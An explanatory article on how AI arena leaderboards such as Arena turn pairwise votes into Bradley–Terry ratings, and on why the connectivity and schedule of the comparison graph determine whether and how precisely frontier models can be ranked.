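# Do AI arena leaderboards need well-connected comparison graphs to rank frontier models reliably?

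## How does an arena turn votes into a ranking?

An AI arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two AI models, without knowing which models wrote them, and vote for the better one. The operator fits a statistical model to the votes and publishes a leaderboard that gives each AI model a single rating. A program can mark a multiple-choice exam, but arenas can also test models on tasks that are hard to mark automatically, such as writing a cover letter. It is hard to get thousands of strangers to grade letters by the same standard, and much simpler to ask them which of two letters they prefer.

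The best-known arena is Arena (arena.ai). Its main text leaderboard, published on 22 November, ranked 427 models from 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520, and Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder with 1,512 each. The tenth-place model had 1,501, 26 points behind the leader. Judging whether that gap is large requires knowing how Arena calculates the points.

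### From Chatbot Arena to Arena

LMSYS, a research group that began at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the site as Chatbot Arena in spring 2023. Its launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), ranked nine models from about 4,700 votes and placed LMSYS's own Vicuna-13B first. The ratings came from the Elo system used in chess, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game.

By December the site had 130,000 votes on more than 40 models, and LMSYS changed the method. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update with the same main title as the launch post, explains why. In chess, recent games should count for more because players improve and decline, but a language model with fixed weights doesn't change, and an arena's operator has every past vote on file. LMSYS therefore began to fit all the votes at once with the Bradley–Terry model, and Arena still does.

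The project moved to its own site, lmarena.ai, in September 2024. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) gives independence as the aim. In April 2025 LMArena announced that it was starting a company, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. It now runs leaderboards for text, images, video, web development and other tasks. In *$100M in eight months*, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reports more than 82 million votes across the whole platform by mid-2026 and over 10 million monthly visitors.

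Arena's revenue comes from AI developers and other businesses that pay for detailed analyses of how models perform with its voters, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*. Developers also enter unreleased models under codenames, which Arena's *FAQ* describes as a way to test many variants and find the best one. So developers use the ratings for product decisions as well as publicity.

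### What happens to one vote

Suppose a visitor asks for a polite email to a landlord about a broken boiler. Two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor can vote for either answer or keep chatting with both models until one seems better. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes two more buttons, "tie" and "both are bad", for visitors who can't decide. After the vote, the site reveals the models' names and draws new models for the next prompt, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains. Only votes cast before the reveal count toward the ranking. Arena also has a mode in which visitors choose the two models themselves, but it excludes those votes.

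Arena excludes some votes before fitting the ranking. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes filters that remove conversations in which the visitor tries to make a model reveal its identity (less than 4% of votes), thin out heavily repeated prompts (around 10%), and drop users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. Since May 2026 Arena has also counted votes from ordinary one-model chats, a tenth of which it turns into battles between two randomly drawn models.

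The vote on the boiler email becomes one line of data that lists the first model, the second model and the winner. The line is the same whether the voter slightly or strongly preferred the winning answer. LMArena has published the code behind its leaderboards, and the basic fit uses only those three entries.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952. It gives each competitor i one number, a strength u_i, and assumes that

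P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_i − u_j))).

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one unit gives the stronger model a 73% chance, whether the strengths are 1 and 0 or 8 and 7, because the formula uses only the difference. Equivalently, u_i − u_j is the natural logarithm of the odds that i beats j. Adding the same constant to every strength changes no prediction, so the analyst has to choose a reference point, for instance by setting one model's strength to zero.

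Nobody observes the strengths. The analyst estimates them by maximum likelihood, which means finding the strengths that would have made the recorded votes most probable. If w_ij is the number of votes in which i beat j, and p_ij is the probability from the formula, the quantity to maximize is

log-likelihood = sum over all pairs of [ w_ij ln(p_ij) + w_ji ln(p_ji) ].

If there are only two models and model i wins 64 of 100 votes, its best-fitting win probability is 64%, and the difference in strength is ln(64/36), or about 0.58. With hundreds of models, a computer has to search for the best-fitting strengths. The strengths it finds predict the same total number of wins for each model as that model actually had. They usually can't match the result of every pairing, because there are far more pairings than strengths.

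Arena's production version uses the formula above at its core, but gives more weight to votes from rare match-ups. It also adds terms for things like answer style, so that a model gains less from formatting alone.

### Reading the points

Leaderboards convert strengths to the scale that chess players know. One unit of u becomes 400/ln(10), or about 173.7 Elo points, and the formula turns into

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400)),

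where R is the rating in points. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1.

| Lead in Elo points | Odds | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 7 | 1.04 to 1 | 51% |
| 26 | 1.16 to 1 | 54% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

The November leader's 7-point lead over the runner-up thus amounts to one win more than an even split in a hundred matchups, and its 26-point lead over tenth place to about four more. The figure 1,527 has no meaning by itself because it depends on where the operator set the zero.

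The Bradley–Terry model has only wins and losses, so an arena must decide how to count ties. In 2023, LMSYS chose to count a tie as half a win and half a loss, so the "win rate" in the table is an expected score based on wins plus half the ties. This choice affects the numbers considerably. Suppose one model beats another 50 times, loses 20 times and ties 30 times. If ties count as halves, it scores 65 out of 100 and leads by about 108 rating points. If ties are excluded, it wins 50 of 70 and leads by about 159.

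Counting a tie as half a win for each model treats it as evidence that the two are equally good, which looks doubtful. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three sets of arena votes in which roughly 30–40% were draws. Draws were hardly more common between closely rated models, and were slightly rarer only among the most unequal tenth of pairings. They were about a third more likely when the prompt was very easy or had a highly objective answer, based on GPT-4.1's labels for a sample of 3,000 battles. When the researchers skipped the rating updates for draws, a match-by-match version of Bradley–Terry predicted later outcomes better, by a relative 1.1%. That gain is small and does not show how to order the top ten, but the results suggest that a tie often carries information about the prompt rather than about the two models.

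### The interval beside the score

A different set of visitors would have produced somewhat different ratings, and the confidence interval indicates how much ratings vary for this reason. If an operator repeated the whole vote collection many times, about 95% of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the rating that unlimited votes of the same kind would produce.

LMSYS first computed the intervals by bootstrapping. It drew a new dataset at random from the recorded votes, refitted the ratings, and repeated this many times to see how much the ratings varied. In July 2025 Arena replaced this with a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with a fraction of the computation.

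If two equally good models are compared 1,000 times, with no other models involved, the observed win rate will fall within about 3 percentage points of 50% in 95% of such experiments. That margin is about 22 Elo points. With 10,000 votes it is still about 7 Elo points, because the margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of votes. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, calls for at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before a model goes on the leaderboard.

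LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* used such margins to answer critics who had pointed out that the same model received different scores. The scores were 1,069 (±27) and 1,054, with a margin of 18 on one side and 22 on the other. These intervals overlap widely, so chance alone could explain the 15-point difference.

Arena also translates the intervals into ranks. It prints a "rank spread" beside each model's place in the order of scores, showing the best and worst ranks that the intervals allow. Under the method Arena describes, a model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of rivals whose upper end lies above its lower end. Suppose three invented models score 1,527, 1,520 and 1,505, each with a margin of 6. The upper two could each be first or second, so they count as tied,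 while the third can only be third. The rule is cautious, because two intervals can overlap a little even when the votes, analysed as a direct comparison of the two models, are enough to separate them.

### The comparison graph

A leaderboard of 427 models has 90,951 possible pairings. Spread evenly, 9.2 million votes would give each pairing about 100, enough to estimate the gap between two equal models only to within about 70 points either way. If ratings used only direct comparisons, nearly all the models on the November list from first place to well below tenth would be tied. LMSYS anticipated this problem at launch, when it had nine models. Its first requirement for a ranking system was that it should work even when it isn't possible to collect enough data on every pair.

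An arena can use indirect evidence to rank two models that have never been compared directly. A comparison graph makes this easier to follow. Each model is a point, and a line joins two models if they have been compared, labelled with the number of votes. Suppose four models, A, B, C and D, are at the corners of a square, in that order. Each side of the square has 100 votes, and the diagonals are missing because A has never been compared with C, or B with D.

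Now suppose A beat B in 64 of 100 votes, and B beat C by the same margin. Each result implies a gap of about 100 points, so this route puts A about 200 points above C. A also beat D 60 to 40, and D beat C 60 to 40. Each of those results implies a gap of about 70 points, so the route through D puts A about 141 points above C. The Bradley–Terry fit chooses one strength for each model so that the predicted wins match every model's actual total, such as A's 124 wins in 200 votes. These strengths put B and D level, with A 85 points above them and C 85 below. A's lead over C is therefore 170 points, between the two routes' estimates, and the fit predicts that A would beat C 73% of the time, even though the two were never compared directly.

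Arena's ratings depend on this kind of inference throughout. Old battles between listed models and models no longer on the leaderboard still help rank the listed ones. Arena noted in August 2025 that these battles reduce the variance of the scores.

The 170-point lead can be wrong in two ways. First, it rests on only 400 votes, and another 400 could easily have produced a lead of 120 or 220. The size of this chance error depends on the number of votes and on which lines of the graph they fall on. Second, the fit assumes that one strength per model is enough to account for every match-up, including those nobody has tried. But C might be good at exactly the things A does badly, and win half their meetings. More votes along the four sides of the square would then narrow the interval around 170 points without correcting the error.

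## When can two models be ranked against each other at all?

In the square of four models, A and C were never compared directly, but each was compared with B and D. Without the votes between B and C and those between A and D, two separate pairs remain. A beat B 64 to 36, and D beat C 60 to 40. These 200 votes provide no evidence about whether A is better than D.

A single ranking requires a connected comparison graph, in which a chain of head-to-head comparisons links every model to every other. The Bradley–Terry fit also requires that, however the models are split into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. Even when both conditions hold, parts of the graph may be linked by so few votes that the ranking is worthless. These conditions are easy to confuse because people use the word "connected" for all of them.

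### No route between two models

Suppose A is rated 1,100 points, B 1,000, C 1,000 and D 1,070. These ratings fit the two recorded results, with a log-likelihood of −132.6. Adding 2,000 points to both C and D leaves A 100 points ahead of B and D 70 points ahead of C. The log-likelihood is still −132.6 because it depends only on the gaps between models that have been compared directly. Shifting C and D together by any other amount doesn't change it either, so infinitely many sets of ratings reach the maximum likelihood. A is ahead of D in some of these sets and behind D in others.

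The gap between A and D is not identifiable, because different values of it predict exactly the same data. Bong and Rinaldo (2022) note in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that no amount of data can settle the order of two items in different groups. With a million more votes between A and B, we could estimate A's lead over B to within a point, but A's position relative to D would still be unknown.

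Every Bradley–Terry fit needs a reference point, which fixes one constant in the scores. Two groups of models with no comparisons between them have two such constants, so choosing a reference point still leaves the offset between the groups unknown. The operator needs that offset to rank models in one group against models in the other.

### Wins in only one direction

Suppose A now meets D ten times and wins all ten. The graph is connected, but there is still no best-fitting set of ratings. If A leads D by 400 points, the log-likelihood of those ten wins is −0.95. At 800 points it is −0.10, and at 1,200 points −0.01. A bigger lead always fits better, so no finite lead is best. The estimated probabilities can equal 0 or 1 (Butler and Whelan, 2000, *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*). If D had also won once, the best-fitting odds would be 10 to 1, which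 corresponds to a 400-point lead for A.

This can happen even if every competitor has lost at least once. *Win-Loss Models*, a chapter on sports analytics, describes a hypothetical case with two conferences, where teams from one win every game against teams from the other. Each team may have lost to another in its own conference, but the results put no upper limit on the gap between the conferences.

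The mathematician Lester Ford Jr. published the exact condition in 1957. However the models are divided into two groups, at least one model in each group must have beaten a model in the other. Once the analyst has chosen a reference point, there is exactly one finite set of best-fitting ratings if and only if this condition holds. Bong and Rinaldo also credit Ernst Zermelo, who worked on the problem in 1929.

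The condition can also be pictured as a graph with an arrow from winner to loser for every recorded win. In *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, Han, Luo and Xu (2026) state Ford's result as a requirement that this graph be strongly connected, meaning that one can follow arrows from any model to any other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives the same necessary and sufficient condition for a family of reference points, which includes setting one model's score to zero and setting the average score to zero.

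Under Ford's condition, however the models are split into an upper and a lower group, some model in the lower group has beaten one in the upper group. If the gap between the groups' ratings grows without limit, the predicted probability of that win falls toward zero and the log-likelihood falls without limit. The ratings that maximize the log-likelihood must therefore be a finite distance apart. They are also unique, up to a shift of all the ratings by the same amount, because the log-likelihood curves downward along any change that alters the gap between two models that have met. In a connected graph, every change except such a shift alters at least one of these gaps.

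Ties make the condition easier to meet on an arena. A tie counted as half a win for each model adds an arrow in both directions, and ties are so common that two models that have met a few dozen times will almost always have arrows both ways. More complex rating models can have additional requirements. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) covers one with separate terms for ties and home advantage, which has a finite fit only if there is at least one tie and the wins satisfy a stricter condition.

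An operator can check Ford's condition only after the votes come in, but Bong and Rinaldo prove a guarantee that applies beforehand. Weight each line of the comparison graph by its number of votes times p(1 − p), where p is the true probability that the first model wins. Then take the graph's algebraic connectivity, λ2, a number that is zero when the graph falls apart and small when it has a bottleneck. For d models,

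if λ2 ≥ 2 ln(d), the chance that Ford's condition fails is at most 2/√d.

With 427 models, as on Arena's November list, the threshold is 12.1 and the chance of failure is at most about 10%. If 427 equally good models each met every other model once, λ2 would be 427/4, or about 107. The true chance of failure would then be almost zero, so the guarantee is loose. Still, it suggests that an arena that spreads its votes evenly will easily meet Ford's condition. The risk comes from bottlenecks and very lopsided match-ups.

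### Linked by a handful of votes

In a hypothetical arena, six models form two groups. The first group has true ratings of 1,450, 1,390 and 1,250, and the second has 1,150, 1,100 and 1,000. Each group has so many votes among its own members that the estimated rating gaps within it are almost exact. Only three votes link the groups, all between the 1,250 model and the 1,150 model. The 1,250 model has a 64% chance of winning each of these votes.

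| Votes won by the 1,250 model | Chance | Its fitted lead over the 1,150 model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | no finite value |
| 2 | 44% | 120 points |
| 1 | 25% | −120 points |
| 0 | 5% | no finite value |

The comparison graph is connected in all four cases. Ford's condition holds only when each model wins at least once, which happens about 69% of the time. Even then, the ranking may be badly wrong. If the 1,250 model wins only one of the three votes, the fit moves the second group up by 220 points relative to the first. The 1,150 model then comes out 20 points behind the 1,390 model instead of the true 240.

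A well-connected graph has no such bottlenecks. Unlike the other two conditions, this is a matter of degree. Han and colleagues prove an error bound for the gap between two models. One term depends on how well the votes link that pair, and another depends on λ2, which reflects the worst bottleneck anywhere in the graph.

In chess, national rating pools may be poorly linked. *Which countries have the most inflated Elo ratings?* (Perea, 2023) starts from the premise that players choosing a tournament often look at entrants' nationalities, because they regard some countries' ratings as inflated and others' as deflated. A plausible reason is that many players meet mostly compatriots, so relatively few games connect one country's ratings to another's, though the pools are not completely isolated.

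### What the software prints anyway

Without the three linking votes, no data remain to place one group of three relative to the other, but rating software will often still print six ratings. One reason is that some programs add a small penalty on large ratings. Arena included one in its description of an extended Bradley–Terry model, partly to ensure a unique solution. The fitting routine documented in winference's *Bradley-Terry Model* applies a small penalty on squared ratings by default.

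The penalty determines where each separate group ends up. Write the rating of each model in a group of k models as c + δ_i, where c is the group's average and the deviations δ_i sum to zero. The votes determine the deviations but have no bearing on c. The sum of squared ratings is

k c² + sum of δ_i²,

which is smallest when c = 0. However small the penalty, it therefore gives every separate group an average of zero. If the program then adds 1,000 points to everything, each group has an average of 1,000.

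The first group's true average is 1,363 and the second's is 1,083. With a negligible penalty and plenty of votes inside each group, the printed list looks like this:

| True rating | Group | Printed rating | True place | Printed place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,450 | first | 1,087 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,150 | second | 1,067 | 4 | 2 |
| 1,390 | first | 1,027 | 2 | 3 |
| 1,100 | second | 1,017 | 5 | 4 |
| 1,000 | second | 917 | 6 | 5 |
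| 1,250 | first | 887 | 3 | 6 |

The 1,150 model is ranked 40 points above the 1,390 model, although it would lose about 80% of their head-to-head comparisons. The third-best model comes last. Within each group the order and the gaps are right, so checking the list against the recorded votes would not reveal the errors.

A model's rating also depends on which other models are in its group. If a model with a true rating of 600 joined the second group, it would lower that group's average to 963. The 1,150 model's published rating would then be 1,188, putting it in first place overall even though the model itself had not changed.

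A different penalty doesn't solve the problem. Arena's description also allows a penalty on the absolute size of the ratings, which centres each group on its median instead of its average. With this penalty, the 1,150 model would still be rated 50 points above the 1,390 one.

Software can produce the same list without any penalty. Clayton explains in *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations* that each vote pushes the two models' ratings by equal amounts in opposite directions. The total of the ratings in an isolated group therefore stays constant while the program searches for the best fit. If all models start at the same rating, each group's average stays at that rating.

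Confidence intervals may not reveal the problem either. Bootstrapping only resamples the recorded votes, so no sample can contain a battle between the groups, and each refit centres the groups the same way. With enough votes inside the groups, the 1,150 model's bootstrap interval will lie entirely above the 1,390 model's.

When the graph is connected but Ford's condition fails, the penalty produces a finite gap whose size depends little on the data. If one model beats another 10–0, a penalty of 0.0001 times the sum of squared strengths (in natural-log units) gives the winner a lead of about 1,610 points. Raising the multiplier to 0.01 cuts the lead to about 910, and we can't tell from the votes which figure is closer to the truth.

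The safest remedy is to check the graph before fitting anything. Butler and Whelan describe a simple procedure based on graph theory that allows a complete analysis even when some estimates don't exist. If the graph splits into two isolated groups, an operator can publish a separate list for each, or collect votes between the groups before publishing a single combined list.

### The seven-model simulation

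In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when match-ups are missing. They gave seven imaginary models true ratings of 1,450 (A), 1,390 (B), 1,250 (C), 1,200 (D), 1,150 (F), 1,101 (E) and 1,000 (G), simulated 2,000 battles without ties, and fitted the results with Chatbot Arena's code. They allowed every possible pairing in one scenario and only some pairings in the other.

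The dense graph, with all 21 pairs, gave the correct order. The restricted graph put F above D and G above E but got the top three right. The paper shows one set of simulated battles and one ranking for each graph, so we can't tell from it how much the results would vary between runs.

The paper calls the restricted graph both "sparse" and "disconnected". Its diagram shows ten win counts, two for each pair that met, and they add up to exactly 2,000, so only five pairs met. Linking seven models takes at least six pairs, so the graph was disconnected, not just sparse, however many battles each pair had. Singh and colleagues also described the result as one about a disconnected graph in their NeurIPS 2025 slides.

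The experiment therefore doesn't show that a sparse but connected graph ranks models badly. If the same 2,000 battles went to six pairs in a chain, with each model meeting only its neighbours in true strength, the standard error of each neighbouring gap would be about 19 points on the usual Elo scale, against true gaps of at least 49. The fit would rank all seven models correctly about 98% of the time. A real operator doesn't know the order in advance and so couldn't arrange this chain, but the calculation shows how much a sixth pair can matter.

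We also can't tell from the two swaps how much disconnection usually distorts a ranking. The printed order depends on which models share a group, and the six-model example shows that a different division can scramble most of the list. Repeating the simulation would average out the luck of individual battles, but it wouldn't supply the missing comparison between groups.

The researchers presented the simulation as a warning about retirement, the practice of ending or nearly ending a model's battles. In its reply, Arena disputed several of the paper's other claims and promised to mark retired models explicitly, but it didn't address the simulation. Retirement alone can't disconnect a graph that includes every vote ever cast. The graph would become disconnected if the operator discarded old votes that connected its parts, or if a new batch of models battled only one another. An arena can avoid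 both problems by keeping its old votes and starting each new model against some established ones, though some models may still be linked by only a few battles.

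## How does the pattern of match-ups set the precision of the ratings?

A few battles between two groups of models are enough to put all of them on one list, but the gap between the groups stays uncertain. An operator can use little more than the vote counts to calculate a standard error, the typical size of the chance error, for the gap between any two models, including two that were never compared directly. The calculation assumes the Bradley–Terry model is correct, so it covers only chance variation in the votes.

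### Comparisons that return a number

The arithmetic is simplest when each comparison gives a margin, such as the points difference in a football game, instead of a vote. For this case, Osting, Brune and Osher (2012), in *Optimal Data Collection For Informative Rankings Expose Well-Connected Graphs*, assume that a comparison between competitors i and j returns the true gap in their ratings, r_i − r_j, plus random noise with variance σ². If there are only two competitors and they meet w times, their average margin has variance σ²/w.

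With more competitors, the analyst looks for the ratings that minimize the sum of squared differences between the observed and predicted margins. Suppose we then move each rating away from its best-fitting value by an amount x_i. The sum of squares rises by

sum over all pairs of w_ij (x_i − x_j)²,

where w_ij is the number of times i and j met. The faster this sum rises, the more sharply the data pin down the ratings.

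In the earlier square of four models A, B, C and D, with 100 comparisons on each side, raising A's rating by one point adds 200 to the sum, because A has 200 comparisons. Raising A and B together also adds 200, from the sides BC and AD. Raising all four adds nothing, since only the gaps between ratings matter. If two large groups share ten comparisons, raising one whole group by a point adds just 10, however many comparisons each group has among its own members. Because this increase is so small, the gap between the groups is poorly known.

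The graph Laplacian, L, is a matrix that holds all the numbers this sum needs. Each model's total goes on the diagonal, and minus the count for each pair goes elsewhere. For the square it is:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| B | −100 | 200 | −100 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −100 | 200 | −100 |
| D | −100 | 0 | −100 | 200 |

Osting and colleagues prove that the Fisher information, the standard measure of how sharply data pin down the unknowns, is this matrix divided by the noise variance:

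Fisher information = L / σ².

The proof is short. Put the average margin of each pair in a list y, and let B be the matrix that turns ratings into gaps, so that y = Br + ε, where ε is the noise. If W is the matrix with the comparison counts on its diagonal, then L = BᵀWB. The least-squares ratings are L⁺BᵀWy, where L⁺ is the inverse of L once we fix the average rating at zero. Substituting for y gives the true ratings plus an error of L⁺BᵀWε. An average over w comparisons has variance σ²/w, so the noise has variance matrix σ²W⁻¹, and

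variance of the ratings = L⁺BᵀW (σ²W⁻¹) WBL⁺ = σ²L⁺LL⁺ = σ²L⁺.

None of the observed margins appears in the answer. A league could compare two fixture lists for precision before anyone has played a game.

### What one vote is worth

A vote carries less information than a margin, and the amount depends on how evenly matched the two models are. Let g be the gap in strength, u_i − u_j, and p the chance that i wins. If i wins, the vote adds ln(p) to the log-likelihood, which has slope 1 − p as g changes. If j wins, it adds ln(1 − p), with slope −p. Since p rises with g at the rate p(1 − p), both slopes fall at that rate. The curvature is therefore p(1 − p) whichever model wins, and this is the Fisher information in one vote.

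For a Bradley–Terry fit, the information matrix is again a graph Laplacian, but with each pair's count multiplied by p(1 − p). The λ2 in Bong and Rinaldo's guarantee comes from this matrix. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) gives the same matrix for an arena where every pair of models meets equally often.

| Gap in Elo points | p(1 − p) | Votes worth as much as 100 votes between equals |
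|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.230 | 109 |
| 200 | 0.183 | 137 |
| 400 | 0.083 | 303 |
| 800 | 0.010 | 2,550 |

A vote between a leading model and a much weaker one adds little information, because the result is predictable. *Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a live leaderboard that favours battles between similarly rated models for this reason. But the top ten models on Arena's November list are already within 26 points of one another, so a vote between any two of them provides at least 0.248 units of information, out of a maximum of 0.25. For those models, almost all the difference between a good and a bad schedule comes from which models meet and how often.

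Unlike the formula for margins, the formula for votes also depends on the true strengths, which are unknown, so the analyst uses the fitted ones instead. For votes, inverting the information matrix also gives only an approximate variance, with an error that shrinks as votes accumulate.

### Ratings as an electrical circuit

From here on, let L be the Laplacian with each count multiplied by p(1 − p). The variance of the estimated gap between models i and j is

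L⁺_ii + L⁺_jj − 2L⁺_ij.

*Using graphs to find the best block designs* (Bailey and Cameron, 2011) gives the equivalent formula for experiments such as crop trials, where it is textbook material. In a crop trial with two plots per field, a fertile field helps both plots, so the researcher learns only from the difference between them. An arena prompt plays the same role as the field, because both models answer the same prompt, whether it is easy or hard.

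The same expression appears in physics as the effective resistance between two points of a circuit. To build the circuit, replace every line of the comparison graph with a resistor whose resistance is

1 / (w_ij p_ij (1 − p_ij)),

which is 4/w_ij when the two models are equally strong. Send one unit of current in at i and take it out at j. By Ohm's law, the currents entering and leaving the circuit equal L times the voltages, so the voltages are L⁺ times those currents, and the voltage difference between i and j is the expression above. The variance of a rating gap is therefore the resistance between the two models, and the standard error is its square root. Multiplying by 173.7 converts the standard error from natural-log units into Elo points.

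The analogy is useful because resistors follow simple rules. Resistances along a single route add up, and when separate routes join the same two points, their conductances (the reciprocals of the resistances) add up.

In the square, the fitted gap along each side is 85 points, so the stronger model's expected win rate is 62%. With 100 votes, each side has a resistance of 1/(100 × 0.62 × 0.38), or 0.042. The routes from A to C through B and through D each have two sides in series, for a resistance of 0.085. Because the two routes are in parallel, their combined resistance is half that, or 0.042. The standard error of A's 170-point lead over C is 173.7 × √0.042, or about 36 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 100 to 240 points.

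Under Rayleigh's monotonicity law, lowering any resistance in a circuit never raises the resistance between any two points. An extra arena vote on any pair of models therefore never makes any rating gap less precise, but it may add almost no precision to the gap that matters.

Chen (2023), in *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality*, also identifies the resistance as the Cramér–Rao bound, the lowest variance that any unbiased estimate of that gap can have. So with the same votes and the same statistical model, no unbiased fitting method can make up for a poor schedule of match-ups.

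### Six models and 1,500 votes

Suppose an operator has six equally strong models and can collect 1,500 votes. In a round robin, each of the 15 pairs gets 100 votes, and every line has a resistance of 0.04. Any two models are linked by their direct line and by four routes through a third model, each with a resistance of 0.08. The other four models are at the same voltage by symmetry, so no current flows between them. The conductances add up to 25 + 4 × 12.5 = 75, so the resistance between the two models is 0.0133 and the standard error is 20 points.

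In a star, the operator compares each of five models with a common baseline, using 300 votes per comparison. Each line now has a resistance of 0.0133, so the gap between the baseline and any other model is as precise as in the round robin. Any two other models are two lines apart, so the gap between them has a standard error of 28 points. Bailey and Cameron remark that scientists tend to prefer experiments with one control treatment because they were taught to design them that way.

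In a chain, each model meets only its neighbours, again with 300 votes per line. The standard error of the rating difference is 20 points between neighbours and 45 points between the two ends, which are five lines apart.

The worst schedule splits the models into two groups of three. Only one pair connects the groups, and it gets 10 votes. The other 1,490 votes go to the six pairs within the groups, about 248 each. The line connecting the groups has a resistance of 0.4, and going from either end of it to another model in the same group adds only 0.011. Two models in different groups, neither of them in the connecting pair, therefore have a total resistance of 0.42 between them, which gives a standard error of 113 points. Unlimited votes within the groups would reduce the error only to 110 points.

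Moving 90 votes from pairs inside the groups to the pair that joins them cuts that standard error from 113 points to 44. Each pair inside a group drops from about 248 votes to 233, and the standard errors within the groups rise only from 18.0 points to 18.6.

| Schedule | Gap measured | Resistance | Standard error (points) | Chance of ordering two models 50 points apart correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
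| Round robin | any two models | 0.013 | 20 | 99% |
| Star | two non-baseline models | 0.027 | 28 | 96% |
| Chain | the two ends | 0.067 | 45 | 87% |
| Two groups, 10 joining votes | across groups, outside the joining pair | 0.421 | 113 | 67% |
| Two groups, 100 joining votes | across groups, outside the joining pair | 0.063 | 44 | 87% |

The last column treats the chance error as normally distributed. With 10 joining votes, the ratings put two models 50 points apart in the right order not much more often than a coin toss would.

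A leaderboard that shows only each model's vote count would not reveal this problem, because the counts are nearly the same in both schedules. Every model has 500 votes in the round robin and either 497 or 507 in the two-group schedule with 10 joining votes.

### The round-robin rule

The same argument works for a round robin of any size. With n equal models and N votes in total, each pair gets m = 2N/(n(n − 1)) votes. The direct line has a conductance of m/4, and each of the n − 2 routes through a third model has m/8. Together they make nm/8, so for every pair

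variance = 8/(nm) = 4(n − 1)/N.

An arena that doubles its number of models needs only about twice as many votes to keep the same precision, even though the number of pairs roughly quadruples, because each vote helps to place many models at once.

The two models' own battles provide only 2/n of the information about the gap between them, where n is the number of models. That is a third with six models and less than half a percent with 427. If all 427 models on Arena's November list were equally strong and had shared their 9.2 million votes evenly, every gap would have a standard error of 2.4 points. The 95% margin would be less than 5 points using all the votes, compared with about 70 using only the pair's own battles. The models on the real list vary widely in strength and their schedule is uneven, so these figures show how precise ratings from that many votes can be, not how precise the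 published scores are.

### Worst case, average and volume

A schedule that makes the estimate of one rating gap more precise usually makes another less precise, so choosing the best schedule requires combining 15 standard errors, or 90,951 of them, into one number. Statisticians who design experiments have three standard criteria for this, named by letters, and all three use the eigenvalues of the information matrix. Each eigenvalue measures how much information the votes give about a particular pattern of changes to the ratings. The eigenvalue for raising every rating by the same amount is always zero, and the criteria ignore it.

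The E-criterion (for "extreme") scores a schedule by the smallest of the remaining eigenvalues, the algebraic connectivity λ2. This eigenvalue corresponds to the pattern of rating changes that the votes constrain least. If λ2 is high, the votes measure every pattern well, so the variance of the estimated gap between any two models is at most 2/λ2.

The A-criterion (for "average") is the average variance over all pairs of models. Bailey and Cameron show that this equals 2 divided by the harmonic mean of the eigenvalues. In the circuit, it corresponds to the sum of the resistances between all pairs of points.

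The D-criterion (for "determinant") treats the ratings as a set. The sets of ratings that fit the data about equally well form an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional version of a confidence interval, and the criterion minimizes its volume. This is equivalent to maximizing the product of the eigenvalues, or their geometric mean. The product is also proportional to a weighted count of the graph's spanning trees, the smallest sets of lines that connect every model, with each tree weighted by the information on its lines.

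| Schedule for six models | λ2 (E) | Average-variance error of a gap, in points (A) | Geometric mean of eigenvalues (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | 150 | 20 | 150 |
| Star | 75 | 26 | 107 |
| Chain | 20 | 31 | 107 |
| Two groups, 100 joining votes | 14 | 34 | 109 |
| Two groups, 10 joining votes | 1.6 | 87 | 73 |

Higher values are better in the λ2 and geometric-mean columns, while lower values are better in the middle column, which shows the square root of the average variance. The round robin is best and the barely joined groups are worst on every criterion, but the order of the schedules in between depends on the criterion.

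The D-criterion scores the star and the chain equally because each graph has exactly one spanning tree, the graph itself, and the same number of votes on each line. It also ranks two groups with 100 joining votes above the star, although the star gives a more precise estimate of the typical gap. A small ellipsoid can still be long and thin, with most of its length along the gap between two groups, so the D-criterion seems a poor choice when the goal is a correct order.

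λ2 can also disagree with the worst single gap. It puts the chain above the two groups with 100 joining votes, yet the worst gap in the chain has a standard error of 45 points, slightly more than the 44 in the two groups. The reason is that λ2 considers every pattern of changes, not just gaps between two models. In the two-group graph, the weakest pattern raises one whole group and lowers the other, which throws off nine gaps at once.

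### When a low λ2 is harmless

None of the criteria gives extra weight to the top of the list, which can make λ2 badly misleading. Suppose that five of the six models are equally good and the sixth is 200 points weaker. In a round robin with 100 votes per pair, λ2 is 110 and the standard error of the rating difference between any two of the five leaders is 20.5 points. Now suppose the operator collects only 4 votes for the weak model against each of the others and moves the saved votes to the pairs of leaders, which then get 148 each.

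λ2 collapses from 110 to 4.4. By the E-criterion the schedule has become 25 times worse. But the leaders' standard errors fall from 20.5 points to 18.0, so their order is more reliable than before. The only casualty is the weak model. Its gap to each leader now has a standard error of 92 points, which still leaves it below any given leader about 98% of the time.

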